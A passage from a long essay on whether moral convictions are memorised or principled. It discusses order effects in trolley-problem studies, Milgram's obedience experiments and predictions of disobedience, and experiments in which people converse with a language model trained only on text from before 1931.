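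She also points out that most philosophers seem to have been unaffected, since even the largest shift in support for the doctrine was 42 percentage points. But that figure is the difference between two separate groups, so it gives only the minimum share of philosophers affected. If reading the cases in the other order would have led some philosophers to accept the doctrine and others to reject it, those changes would have partly cancelled out.

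Rini's point about memory is a problem for anyone who hoped to use order effects to detect memorised convictions. A memorised answer should stay the same when the order of examples changes, because the person only has to recall it. Nora would say that slavery was wrong whatever we had asked her just before. The philosophers who were swayed by order were probably judging the case afresh rather than reciting an answer, at least in the switch case.

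Order also affects some verdicts much more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) argue that it changes only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just read about an act they reject. The 2015 results roughly fit this, since ratings of the switch case moved by a full point and ratings of the footbridge case by 0.3. If the pattern holds more widely, reading about something else first is unlikely to soften people's condemnation of a slave auction, but reading about the auction first might well make them less tolerant of the brickworks.

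The order in which a whole profession encounters its examples may matter too. Thomson used a variant called the loop case to challenge the doctrine. The side-track curves back to the main track, so the boxcar would still reach the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. If it is acceptable to pull the lever here, it seems acceptable to use someone as a means. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that people's verdicts on the loop case depend on the context in which they consider it.

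The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that his colleagues accept pulling the lever in such cases partly because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the switch. He gave undergraduates the footbridge case and then a looping case of his own, before they had heard of the switch, and most of those willing to give an opinion thought it would be wrong to kill the one person. This was a show of hands in a lecture, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in a preliminary look at published papers, found no strong link between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions. But if Otsuka is right, some ethicists hold a memorised conviction about the loop, even though each would give a sophisticated argument for it.

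### Whether ethicists judge cases better

Philosophers have often replied to experiments on the public that only expert intuitions count, just as mathematicians needn't worry about what most people think of infinite sets. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested this "expertise defence" with five changes of wording or presentation. In one case, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Participants judged whether Carl should make the noises, but some read that this would result in the swimmers being saved and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's judgments, but not those of ethicists.

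Wiegmann conceded in the comments that the result for this case would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would bet on it holding up. Across all five cases, the changes affected both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Ethicists did especially badly on a choice between two programmes for fighting a disease, where describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost changes which programme people prefer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the riskier programme when the descriptions mentioned deaths, and 32 per cent when they mentioned lives saved.

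Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reviews the evidence and concludes that this kind of expertise is "largely a myth". He describes an experiment in which ethicists judged pushing a person onto the track differently depending on whether they had first seen a version with two options or one with four extra options in between. Laypeople showed no significant effect. He contrasts philosophy with chess, where grandmasters were not susceptible to an order effect that influenced ordinary masters. Chess players find out quickly and reliably when they have misjudged a position, but ethicists get no such feedback on their judgments about footbridge cases.

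*Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar*, lecture slides from 2025–26, quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's advice to trust intuition when past experience resembles the present situation and has brought plenty of valid feedback. Some trolley cases meet neither condition. Slavery is less remote, since nearly everyone has some experience of pain, of having to obey and of missing someone. Unsteady judgments about those trolley cases are therefore a poor guide to how steady people would be about slavery.

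Some philosophers defend a narrower kind of expertise. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think the expertise defence can partly succeed if we distinguish the practices that make up philosophical inquiry. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that ethicists are good at working out what follows from a moral theory, whether or not they are better than other people at choosing the true one. He offers no experiment, but his argument is compatible with the results so far. An ethicist could explain exactly what the doctrine of double effect implies about a trapdoor and still be unsure, depending on what she had just read, whether to believe the doctrine. Training seems to help more with applying a principle than with having a settled commitment to it.

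### From one case to the next

We can extend a verdict to a new case by applying a principle, as Tomas did at the brickworks. We can also compare cases directly, which the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning. Someone who condemns one act and accepts a similar one looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she finds none, she has to change one of her verdicts. The Germantown Quakers reasoned like this when they compared buying slaves with buying stolen goods.

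Comparing cases is probably the easier way for Nora to reach a view of her own, because she doesn't have to state a rule. She could start with her memorised verdict on slavery, find no important difference at the brickworks, and condemn the brickworks too. But she can't determine from consistency alone which verdict to change. A slaveholder's son could make the same comparison, also find no important difference, and conclude that the brickworks must be fine. Both would have worked out their new verdict from one they inherited. To get beyond that inherited verdict, they would have to ask what makes slavery right or wrong.

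When a principle conflicts with a verdict on a particular case, philosophers disagree about which to trust. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, quote Peter Singer's suspicion that our verdicts on particular cases probably come from "discarded religious systems", "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that once helped a group survive. If so, the verdicts are the memorised part of our morality, and we would do better to start from principles that are as close to self-evident as possible.

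Lerner and Leslie reply that people accept universal principles too easily. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't, but people often also accept "all ducks lay eggs", which is false. In one experiment, four-year-olds looked at a picture of eight imaginary animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. In about half the trials, they agreed that all gorps have curly hair. Lerner and Leslie think adults make a similar mistake when they move from "lying is wrong", which allows exceptions such as lying to save someone from a murderer, to "lying is always wrong". So people can also accept a principle because it sounds right, and a good counterexample should sometimes defeat it.

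### Judging without principles

Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that moral principles play no substantive role in moral thought and judgement, according to *Moral Knowledge and Intuitions*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject. This view is called particularism. His main argument is that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from a library. On this view, a good judge notices how the facts combine in each case, and a rule would only hinder her.

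One reply is that both situations fall under a better principle, that things should be returned to whoever has a right to them. A particularist may well find an exception to that too, but a principle can have exceptions and still be useful, as "lying is wrong" does. And someone who reliably judges new cases well must be responding to something those cases share with earlier ones, even if she can't put it into words. Otherwise her experience of the earlier cases wouldn't help her.

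We don't have to settle this to distinguish memorised from principled convictions. Dancy's good judge resembles Sliwa's Julie, who responds to what makes an act right but can't explain it. Neither relies on other people's opinions. Someone can also hold a view on principle without believing that the principle decides every case.

The order experiments are more of a problem for particularists, because someone who judges case by case has to be responding to the case. Jeremy Pierce, a particularist who commented on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that philosophers who choose a principle to fit their verdicts are doing ethics properly. Schwitzgebel answered that the problem was that something the philosophers themselves wouldn't accept as a reason had influenced their verdicts. Dancy's judge may give a fact different weight in different situations, but the order in which she reads two cases isn't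 a fact about either situation.

### A lever that opens a trapdoor

Suppose Nora and Tomas take an ethics course. Both come away saying it is fine to pull the lever in the switch case, because the one person's death is only a side effect of saving five. We can change the case in three ways and see what each says.

We first change the setting by asking about Carl and the shark. The fisherman's death is also a side effect, so Tomas says that Carl may make the noises. Nora may hesitate, but if she notices that it is five against one again, she can reuse her old answer and agree with him. A new setting can also bring in differences that matter. Gold and her colleagues moved the switch case to a game show, where pressing a button saves five contestants from losing £200,000 each but costs another contestant the same amount. People had thought it more right for a passenger on the train to act than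 for an onlooker, but on the game show they thought it more right for an audience member to act than for a contestant. A person who changed her answer here might have a good reason.

Next we change the order and ask about the footbridge first. Nora still gives the answers she learned. Tomas, who is thinking about it, may begin to have doubts about the lever. If we took steadiness as a sign of principle, we would wrongly pick Nora as the principled one.

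Finally we keep the boxcar, the five people and the lever, but the lever now opens a trapdoor under a man on the bridge, whose body will stop the boxcar. Nora has learned that pulling the lever is fine, so she says so again and adds that the man's death is only a side effect. Tomas notices that the plan wouldn't work without the man. The change reveals that Nora memorised her answer, because the case still looks familiar but her reason no longer applies.

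We should be careful about applying this to other people. Someone who accepts the trapdoor but not the push may sincerely think that laying hands on the victim is what matters. The average rating for the trapdoor was between those for the switch and the footbridge, which suggests that contact does matter to many people. People may also be unsure what their principle covers. In the 2015 study, 60 per cent of non-philosophers who had read the footbridge case endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but only 50 per cent of those who had read the trapdoor case did, although the man is used as a means in both. We should therefore ask someone how the trapdoor differs from the switch before we decide that they are reciting.

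With the brickworks, we made the opposite change, keeping what is wrong with slavery and dropping the familiar name.

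## Predicted and actual disobedience in Milgram's experiment

George's students claimed that they would have spoken out against slavery, which is a prediction about conduct as well as judgement. Nobody can check what they would have done in Charleston, but psychologists have checked similar predictions. They describe a situation in which someone in authority asks for something wrong, ask people how they would respond, and compare the answers with what others did in that situation. The best-known of these situations is the one that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, set up in the early 1960s.

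### Thirty switches

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met a second volunteer, who was Milgram's accomplice, and the two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher". The participant saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room, felt a sample shock of 45 volts, and sat down at a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. He was told to give a shock whenever the learner made a mistake, moving up one switch each time.

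The shock machine was fake, and the learner's mistakes were scripted. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a participant objected, the experimenter used four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the participant still refused after the fourth. Participants knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened.

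Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen men stopped between 300 and 375, and the other 26, or 65 per cent, went on to 450. The average highest shock was 405 volts.

Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how many Americans in a hundred would go to the end, and their answers ranged from none to three. According to his later essay *The Perils of Obedience*, psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand to do so and thought most people would stop by 150 volts. In the version the essay describes, the learner complains much earlier and demands to be let out at 150 volts, but Milgram reports that 25 of 40 participants still finished.

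People don't seem to have become more defiant since then. For ethical reasons, researchers who repeat the experiment now stop it at 150 volts. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) used this limit, recruited participants online and used a smaller machine connected to a computer. They found levels of obedience close to Milgram's.

### Expecting better of oneself

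The students and psychiatrists were predicting what other people would do. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, Mazzocco, Reitler and colleagues (2025) had 414 adults read a vivid account of the experiment and say where they and the average person would stop. On a scale from 1 to 31, they expected to stop at about 7 and the average person at about 12. On Milgram's machine, the seventh switch was labelled 105 volts and the twelfth 180. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above the average person, here in moral courage.

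Half of the participants also read that 65 per cent of people in the real study had continued to the maximum shock. This raised their estimates for the average person but not for themselves.

The account in the study's materials, *Basic Instructions for Participants*, made stopping look easier than it was. It tells readers that the experiment will end if they refuse a fourth time. Milgram's participants didn't know this, and at the equivalent moment they had heard only that they had no choice. This difference may partly explain why the estimates were so low. It doesn't explain why people expected to stop before everyone else, since they imagined the average person in the same situation.

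Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, found much the same in Poland. They showed 564 adults a six-minute video about the procedure that left out the results. They then asked each adult which switch would be the last they would press themselves, which would be the last the average person would press, and whether they had already heard of the experiment. The table gives the average answers in volts.

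| | Themselves | The average person |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of Milgram's experiment | 94 | 161 |
| Had heard of it (89 people) | 111 | 203 |

People who knew about Milgram's work expected more obedience from the average person than those who did not, but the two groups' predictions about themselves did not differ significantly. Two later studies, with 1,617 participants in total, described a biomedical task in which following instructions would kill an animal. Participants again expected to stop sooner than others would, and those who knew about obedience research expected others to go further. In one study this knowledge was unrelated to participants' predictions about themselves, and in the other those who knew about the research expected to stop even earlier.

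Vanity doesn't explain the whole mistake. If Milgram's average of 405 volts is a fair guide to what the Poles would have done, even those who had heard of the experiment underestimated the average person by about 200 volts. They placed themselves about 90 volts lower still. So most of the error in their predictions about themselves came from misjudging people in general.

Someone who hears the 65 per cent figure may have a reason not to apply it to herself, because she knows more about herself than about the average person. But she would need strong evidence. If 35 per cent of people refuse to go to the end, she can be 90 per cent sure of refusing only if she has some trait that is about 17 times as common among those who refuse as among those who obey, and it is hard to think of such a trait.

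### A request in Amsterdam

Milgram's experiment is unusual enough that people might fail to picture it. Researchers at VU University in Amsterdam tried something closer to ordinary life. An experimenter told each student about a sensory deprivation study in Rome. The volunteers had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers there had refused when two asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part. The message had to include at least two words from a list such as "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the bad effects.

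He then left the student alone for three minutes to think, and for another seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee. A separate group of students read a description of the procedure and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| | Wrote the message | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |
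| What 138 others predicted for themselves | 4% | 32% | 65% |
| What they predicted for the average student | 19% | 44% | 37% |

The students were too optimistic about themselves and nearly as over-optimistic about everyone else. A student could refuse by saying no once, had time to reflect, and knew the people who might get hurt. None of the six personality traits the researchers measured distinguished students who complied from those who refused or reported the study. But only 35 students refused or reported it, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

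Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had first written the message. They apparently saw that something was wrong but did what the experimenter asked anyway, then reported him anonymously. Anyone who looked only at whether they complied would have concluded that they saw nothing wrong with the study.

People can also behave better than they predict. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students in Toronto 15 tedious sums and promised them five dollars for getting at least ten right. They warned the students that a software fault would show the answer if they pressed the space bar, and let them believe nobody could tell if they did. Students who took the test cheated on 0.96 sums on average. Others, who went through the same sums and said whether they would cheat on each, predicted that they would cheat on 4.82. The two groups had only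 39 people in total, but a larger pilot study had found the same difference.

The researchers also recorded heart activity and sweating, and students who could really cheat reacted more strongly than those imagining it. They suggest that people predict badly because they can't call up the emotions they would have at the time. If so, people could behave either better or worse than they predict. A student alone with the space bar may feel an unexpected pang of guilt and behave better than she predicted. In Milgram's laboratory the unexpected feeling was often embarrassment. Milgram thought that participants were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off, which sounds trivial to someone reading about it. A student imagining Charleston may similarly overlook how awkward it would be to contradict her host at dinner.

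### Four strangers in favour of torture

Some people may hold their views in a way that protects them from this kind of pressure. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the belief that one's attitude on an issue reflects one's core beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people, for instance, how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*). Moral conviction is therefore not the same as a principled commitment. Nora could sincerely give the highest rating when asked about slavery, because the question is about how she sees her belief, not what it depends on.

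Skitka and her colleagues argue that moral convictions are comparatively resistant to influence from authorities and peers. When the US Supreme Court ruled on whether states could allow doctors to assist suicide, people's moral conviction about the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling as fair than their earlier opinion of the Court's legitimacy. In another experiment, participants who had read about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal a borrowed pen. However, rejecting a distant court's ruling is much easier than refusing an experimenter who is waiting for you to continue.

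Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, put people under more direct pressure. They analysed the answers of 163 American students who had said beforehand that they opposed interrogating suspected terrorists with methods such as sleep deprivation and waterboarding. Each student sat at a computer that seemed to be linked to four other people, whom she expected to meet soon to discuss the subject. She saw their opinions before giving her own. The other four were fictitious, and in one condition they all supported the methods, while in the second condition one of them slightly opposed the methods.

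The students' average rose from −2.28 beforehand to −0.20 in front of the group, on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Eighty per cent had become less opposed. We can infer from the average alone that at least about a fifth no longer opposed the methods at all. The students' answers hardly changed when they believed they had disconnected from the group and answered again in private.

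Students with stronger moral conviction gave way less, even allowing for how certain they were and how important they thought the issue was. But moral conviction explained only about 2 per cent more of the variation in answers. Each extra point on its five-point scale reduced the shift by about a third of a point. Having one lukewarm ally in the group reduced it by almost 0.9 points, nearly as much as three extra points of conviction.

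This is close to the test of robustness we wanted. Nobody gave the students an argument or told them anything new about waterboarding. They learned only what four strangers seemed to think, and many changed their verdicts, apparently sincerely. They may have repeated their public answer in private only to avoid contradicting themselves, since they had given it moments earlier. We also don't know whether they went back to their old view the next day. Still, the result raises more doubt about the students' convictions than anything in Milgram's experiment, because it concerns their moral judgments as well as their behaviour.

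People's intentions to resist may also be a poor guide to whether they will. Aramovich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hornsey and others, in which students with strong moral convictions said they were more willing to speak out after learning that most of their fellow students disagreed with them, but their behaviour did not show the same effect.

### Lacking a principle or failing to act on it

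Milgram's participants kept all their background knowledge. Almost everyone they knew would have agreed that it is wrong to go on hurting a man who wants to stop. The experimenter told them to do it anyway, and there are at least two possible explanations for why a participant obeyed. He may have had no principle of his own about hurting people, only a habit of doing what was usual, and in an unfamiliar laboratory he let the scientist tell him what that was. Or he may have judged that he ought to stop and failed to do so.

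In another version of the experiment, participants could choose any switch they liked. The average shock was below 60 volts, and 38 out of 40 people never went past 150 volts. Milgram uses this to show that ordinary people have no great wish to hurt anyone. But the result fits both explanations, since someone like Nora, who avoids hurting people because that is how everyone behaves, would also have chosen the low switches.

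The obedient participants' behaviour is better evidence for the second explanation. Many of them sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. In 1963 Milgram inferred from what they said that they were often "acting against their own values". The essay gives the example of Fred Prozi (probably a pseudonym), who told the experimenter at 180 volts that he wasn't going to kill the man in there. He asked who would take responsibility and protested repeatedly, but went on to 450 volts.

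Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, refused to continue after 210 volts. She pointed out that the learner had a heart condition and said that they were all there of their own free will. Prozi obeyed, but he was worried about the learner too, and later asked what would happen if the man was dead. Someone who read only their objections would have trouble guessing which of them had obeyed.

Skitka and colleagues object that Milgram never asked participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms, so we can't know whether they sacrificed a moral belief. A person can tremble because screaming is horrible to listen to, without having decided that he ought to stop. This is a fair criticism of any claim about all 26 men who finished. It is less convincing about Prozi, or about the participants who, in Milgram's account, were totally convinced that what they were doing was wrong and took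 comfort in having been on the right side inwardly. They judged correctly but acted badly, like the opponents of slavery who kept their principles to themselves, although those opponents did no harm by keeping quiet.

### Following orders or helping science

A participant may also have weighed the learner's pain against something else he cared about. Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* mentions one advantage of this view. If people just have a strong tendency to obey, it is hard to explain why some refused and why the number who refused varied with the circumstances.

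The experimenter's four replies offer a way to test this. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to science, while "You have no other choice" is an order. In an experiment modelled on Milgram's, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, found that people were more likely to continue the more a reply appealed to scientific goals, and less likely the more it sounded like an order. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, cites clear evidence that participants in the original experiments remained aware of the learner's distress while they were shocking him.

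If this is right, some of those who obeyed acted on their own judgement, having concluded, perhaps reluctantly, that the research was worth the pain. They also had false beliefs about the facts, because Milgram's experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused no lasting damage.

But some recent evidence counts against this view. Grzyb and colleagues told some of their participants in 2025 that the study was scientific and others that it was for marketing, and ran some sessions outside a university. Neither change made a significant difference to obedience. People who obey for the sake of science should presumably be less willing to do so for an advertiser. (In Birney's online experiments, people did complete more of an unpleasant task for neuroscience than for social science in two studies, but a third didn't reproduce this.)

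*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 original recordings. For every shock, participants were supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Those who went to the end got at least one step wrong in 48 per cent of the sequences, compared with 31 per cent for those who quit. Most often they read the next question while the learner was still screaming, so that he couldn't have heard it. A person who cared about the memory research would have seen that this ruined it.

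The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. Participants broke the rules more as the protests got worse and kept doing so until the last shock. Many of those who quit had left by then, which may account for some of the difference. The tapes also don't show whether people broke the rules out of indifference or panic. Kaposi and Sumeghy themselves think the experimenter's silence as the procedure fell apart put participants under a kind of coercion.

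Probably no single explanation covers every participant, as Hollander and Turowetz (2018) argue in *Multiple compliant processes*, their reply to Haslam and Reicher. Morris Braverman, a social worker whom Milgram describes, comes closest to the type of participant who believed in the research. He told the interviewer that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". A year later, he was appalled that he had valued a memory experiment more than not hurting someone helpless.

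Braverman may be a better warning than Prozi for a student who imagines herself in Charleston. She may trust herself to refuse if a man in authority insists that she do something she believes is cruel. But few slaveholders would have asked that of her. They would have told her that the slaves needed an owner's care and that she was helping to provide it.

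## Conversations with a language model trained on text from before 1931

People today can't set aside what they know about the last century. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside the result of a war in Nepal that they had read about minutes earlier, and a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the Second World War, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs*. Some researchers have therefore turned to historically bounded language models. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, so that it can answer questions. A historically bounded model learns only from text published before a chosen date. Telling a present-day model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't remove what it learned about later years, which still affects its answers.

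In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well such pretending works by telling three models to ignore everything after a certain date. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time when a question was directly about something that had changed since that date, but 19.2 per cent of the time when a later event had only influenced the subject of the question. For example, a model pretending to know nothing after 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but it may give 2021 because the pandemic delayed them.

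Models that reason step by step before answering did better, at 48 to 72 per cent. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, wrote better instructions, but by their stricter measure even the best combination of model and instructions failed on almost three in ten of these indirect questions. Stronger models may pretend more convincingly, but like Fischhoff's students, they would still have to suppress what they know. Kocur (2026), whose *Wieszcz-XIX* describes models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, writes that a model trained only on old text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress".

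### Whether people used to be better

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions from 1949 to 2019 that asked Americans whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

If morality had declined, people's reports of how their contemporaries behave should have got worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about this behaviour that American surveys had repeated between 1965 and 2020, including whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers, so they concluded that the decline is probably an illusion.

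They suggest that two habits of mind could produce it. We pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, which makes the present look worse than it is. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If so, people should see no decline in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. In one study, participants rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave people in 2021 an average of 4.27, people in the year of their own birth 5.13, and people 40 years before that 5.05. On average, they thought the decline had begun around the time they were born.

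### Predicting an old model's verdicts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a model trained only on historical text would weaken this belief. They used Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model (119 people).

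Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and how well those people lived up to those values. They learned which kind of model they would be talking to only after giving these ratings. They then asked the model two set questions and one of their own.

Participants next tried to predict how the model would complete four sentences, drawn at random from twelve. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, with blanks for a verdict and a reason. Participants had up to three attempts per sentence and received a score after each one. Finally, they talked freely with the model again and repeated their ratings. Half of them finished within 22 minutes.

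| | Talkie: before | Talkie: after | GPT-5.5: before | GPT-5.5: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much people 100 years ago valued being moral (1–7) | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating for today minus rating for 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| The same difference for living up to one's values | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.86 | −0.65 |
| Participants who thought people value being moral less today | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

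The gap between ratings of people in the past and people today narrowed by 0.79 points more in the Talkie group (Cohen's *d* = 0.56). For living up to one's values, it narrowed by 0.61 points more (*d* = 0.39). The gap narrowed because participants came to think worse of people a century ago, while their ratings of people today hardly changed.

The Talkie group also agreed more strongly that talking to the model had changed how they saw history and the present, but they were not significantly more likely to say it had led them to rethink their own values. Many wrote that their values had not changed but that they now saw more clearly how much moral judgement depends on its time. One participant wondered which present-day beliefs would shock later generations.

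It is unclear whether their new view of the past was more accurate. The surveys of everyday behaviour go back only to 1965, so they don't show how kind people were in the 1920s. The twelve sentences concerned matters such as contraception, abortion, the death penalty, marriage between people of different races, same-sex relations and women in high office, not everyday kindness or honesty, and someone can value kindness highly while having a narrow idea of who is owed it.

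Yakura and colleagues accept that these subjects may have driven part of the change. Many of the Americans in Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys already made an exception for them. For instance, 59 per cent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, even though most people saw a general decline. Conversations with Talkie may have reminded participants of this exception without correcting their general belief.

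### Four conditions for a fair test

Yakura and colleagues set out four questions that researchers must answer before they can draw conclusions from an experiment like this:

1. Which texts is the model based on, and what can those texts represent?
2. Does the cutoff date hold for the whole system that participants use?
3. What exactly did participants encounter, and how much of it did the researchers fix in advance?
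4. What was the same for the comparison group, and what was not?

Talkie's training data included some information from after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and that the current one has picked up some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. They also used present-day models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they admit must have influenced its behaviour. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this step in *A Language Model from 1913*, teaching their model to answer questions from examples whose answers used almost no words beyond those in an old source passage. But modern influence would presumably make Talkie's moral verdicts less old-fashioned, so it probably didn't cause the contrast that participants noticed.

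The choice of sentences is a more likely source of exaggeration. The researchers adapted them from old opinion polls, and for one of their two sources they looked first at the questions on which public opinion had changed most. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve sentences. After sampling each model 25 times, the researchers also chose a single answer for each sentence in advance, preferring the most common verdict. On euthanasia and on hitting children, the sampled answers fell on both sides. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so the researchers made it choose one. Participants therefore encountered more definite opinions than the models give by default.

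The two groups differed in more than the date of their model's training texts. Talkie is a smaller and less capable model with an antique style, and its users knew they were talking to something from the past. When the researchers repeated the question about people 100 years ago, these users could easily have guessed how their answers were expected to change. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell further in the Talkie group, although Talkie was not trained on any text from that time. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants adjusted those ratings to fit their new view of the more distant past. That is possible, but a general wish to give the expected answer would produce a similar result.

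Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design as Talkie on modern web pages, which would provide a better comparison. Until someone uses it, we can say only that talking to Talkie changed people's beliefs for at least a few minutes, not that its lack of text from the past century caused the change.

### What the old texts teach

Talkie's completions sound like writing from another age. It generated text calling the death penalty for murder justifiable because the crime is so dreadful, and text disapproving of interracial marriage on the ground that racial difference would make a harmonious marriage harder. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements from their period.

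Talkie's answers are not a reliable guide to what people thought in 1930. That year is only the latest date of its texts, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) notes, and its makers taught it to converse partly from an etiquette manual of 1859. Such texts also heavily over-represent people who could write, publish and get a library to keep their work. Almost 98 per cent of the text used to train Luo and colleagues' model comes from one collection of library books. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. An article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), reports that three researchers who analysed Talkie found serious historical distortions.

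Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest polls they could find. They matched on five of the eight Gallup questions. The polls date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, so we can't tell whether the three mismatches are the model's errors or real changes of opinion.

These limits would be worse for testing moral views on slavery. Talkie's texts cover the abolition of American slavery and 65 years of later writing that approved of abolition, so we would need a model whose texts stopped at about 1830. Such a model would have few texts by enslaved people. Newspaper advertisements for runaways are evidence that the people who fled objected to slavery, but owners wrote them, so a model trained on a thousand of them would mostly learn how owners describe runaways. Sampling a model repeatedly and keeping its most common verdict would also hide dissenters like Benjamin Lay, whose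 book would be one of many in the training texts.

Suppose somebody overcame all this and built a perfect model of the texts of 1830. It still couldn't tell us whether Nora's or Tomas's conviction is robust. For that we need *V*(*F*, *A*, *B* without *b*), the same person's verdict without one part of what she knows. The model gives us at best

*V*(*F*, *A′*, *B′*),

where *B′* is the background that the old texts supply and *A′* stands for whatever abilities the program has. Nobody could judge anything with no background at all, and this method doesn't try to provide that. It replaces today's consensus with an older one, and today's factual beliefs with older ones, including false beliefs about race. We saw with the traveller to Charleston that someone who absorbs such beliefs may change her verdict without having memorised the original one.

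The model and a person of its period also differ in their abilities. Harman thinks that ordinary life gives everyone evidence about right and wrong, beginning with the badness of their own pain. Talkie learned about pain from what people had written about it. If Harman is right, a person who grew up in 1830 would have had evidence against slavery that no collection of texts contains, whether or not he used it. So when a historically bounded model defends something cruel, we learn that the texts of its period teach people to defend it, but not that Tomas would have defended it. Nor would a humane answer from the model show that he would have objected.

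Such a model might be more useful as a debating partner. Yakura and colleagues imagine a game in which players try to change the past and can persuade its inhabitants only with arguments that would have made sense at the time. Some of their participants had already begun to argue this way unprompted, pointing out that Talkie's answers supported equality in general but denied it to particular groups. The Germantown Quakers used the same kind of argument with their neighbours.

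We could ask Nora and Tomas to persuade a language model trained on text up to 1830 that the slave auction in Charleston is wrong. Both would keep everything they know, including today's consensus, and Nora could still borrow an argument from a book. The model might also accept a bad argument or reject a good one, so we should judge their arguments, not whether they persuade it. But Nora couldn't rely on telling it that everybody knows slavery was wrong, because the texts it was trained on don't agree about that, so we would find out what other reasons she can give.

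## G. A. Cohen's example: convictions that depend on where one was educated

Training a model on old text replaces most of what people now take for granted with what people wrote in another century. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a much smaller change, studying at one excellent university instead of another.

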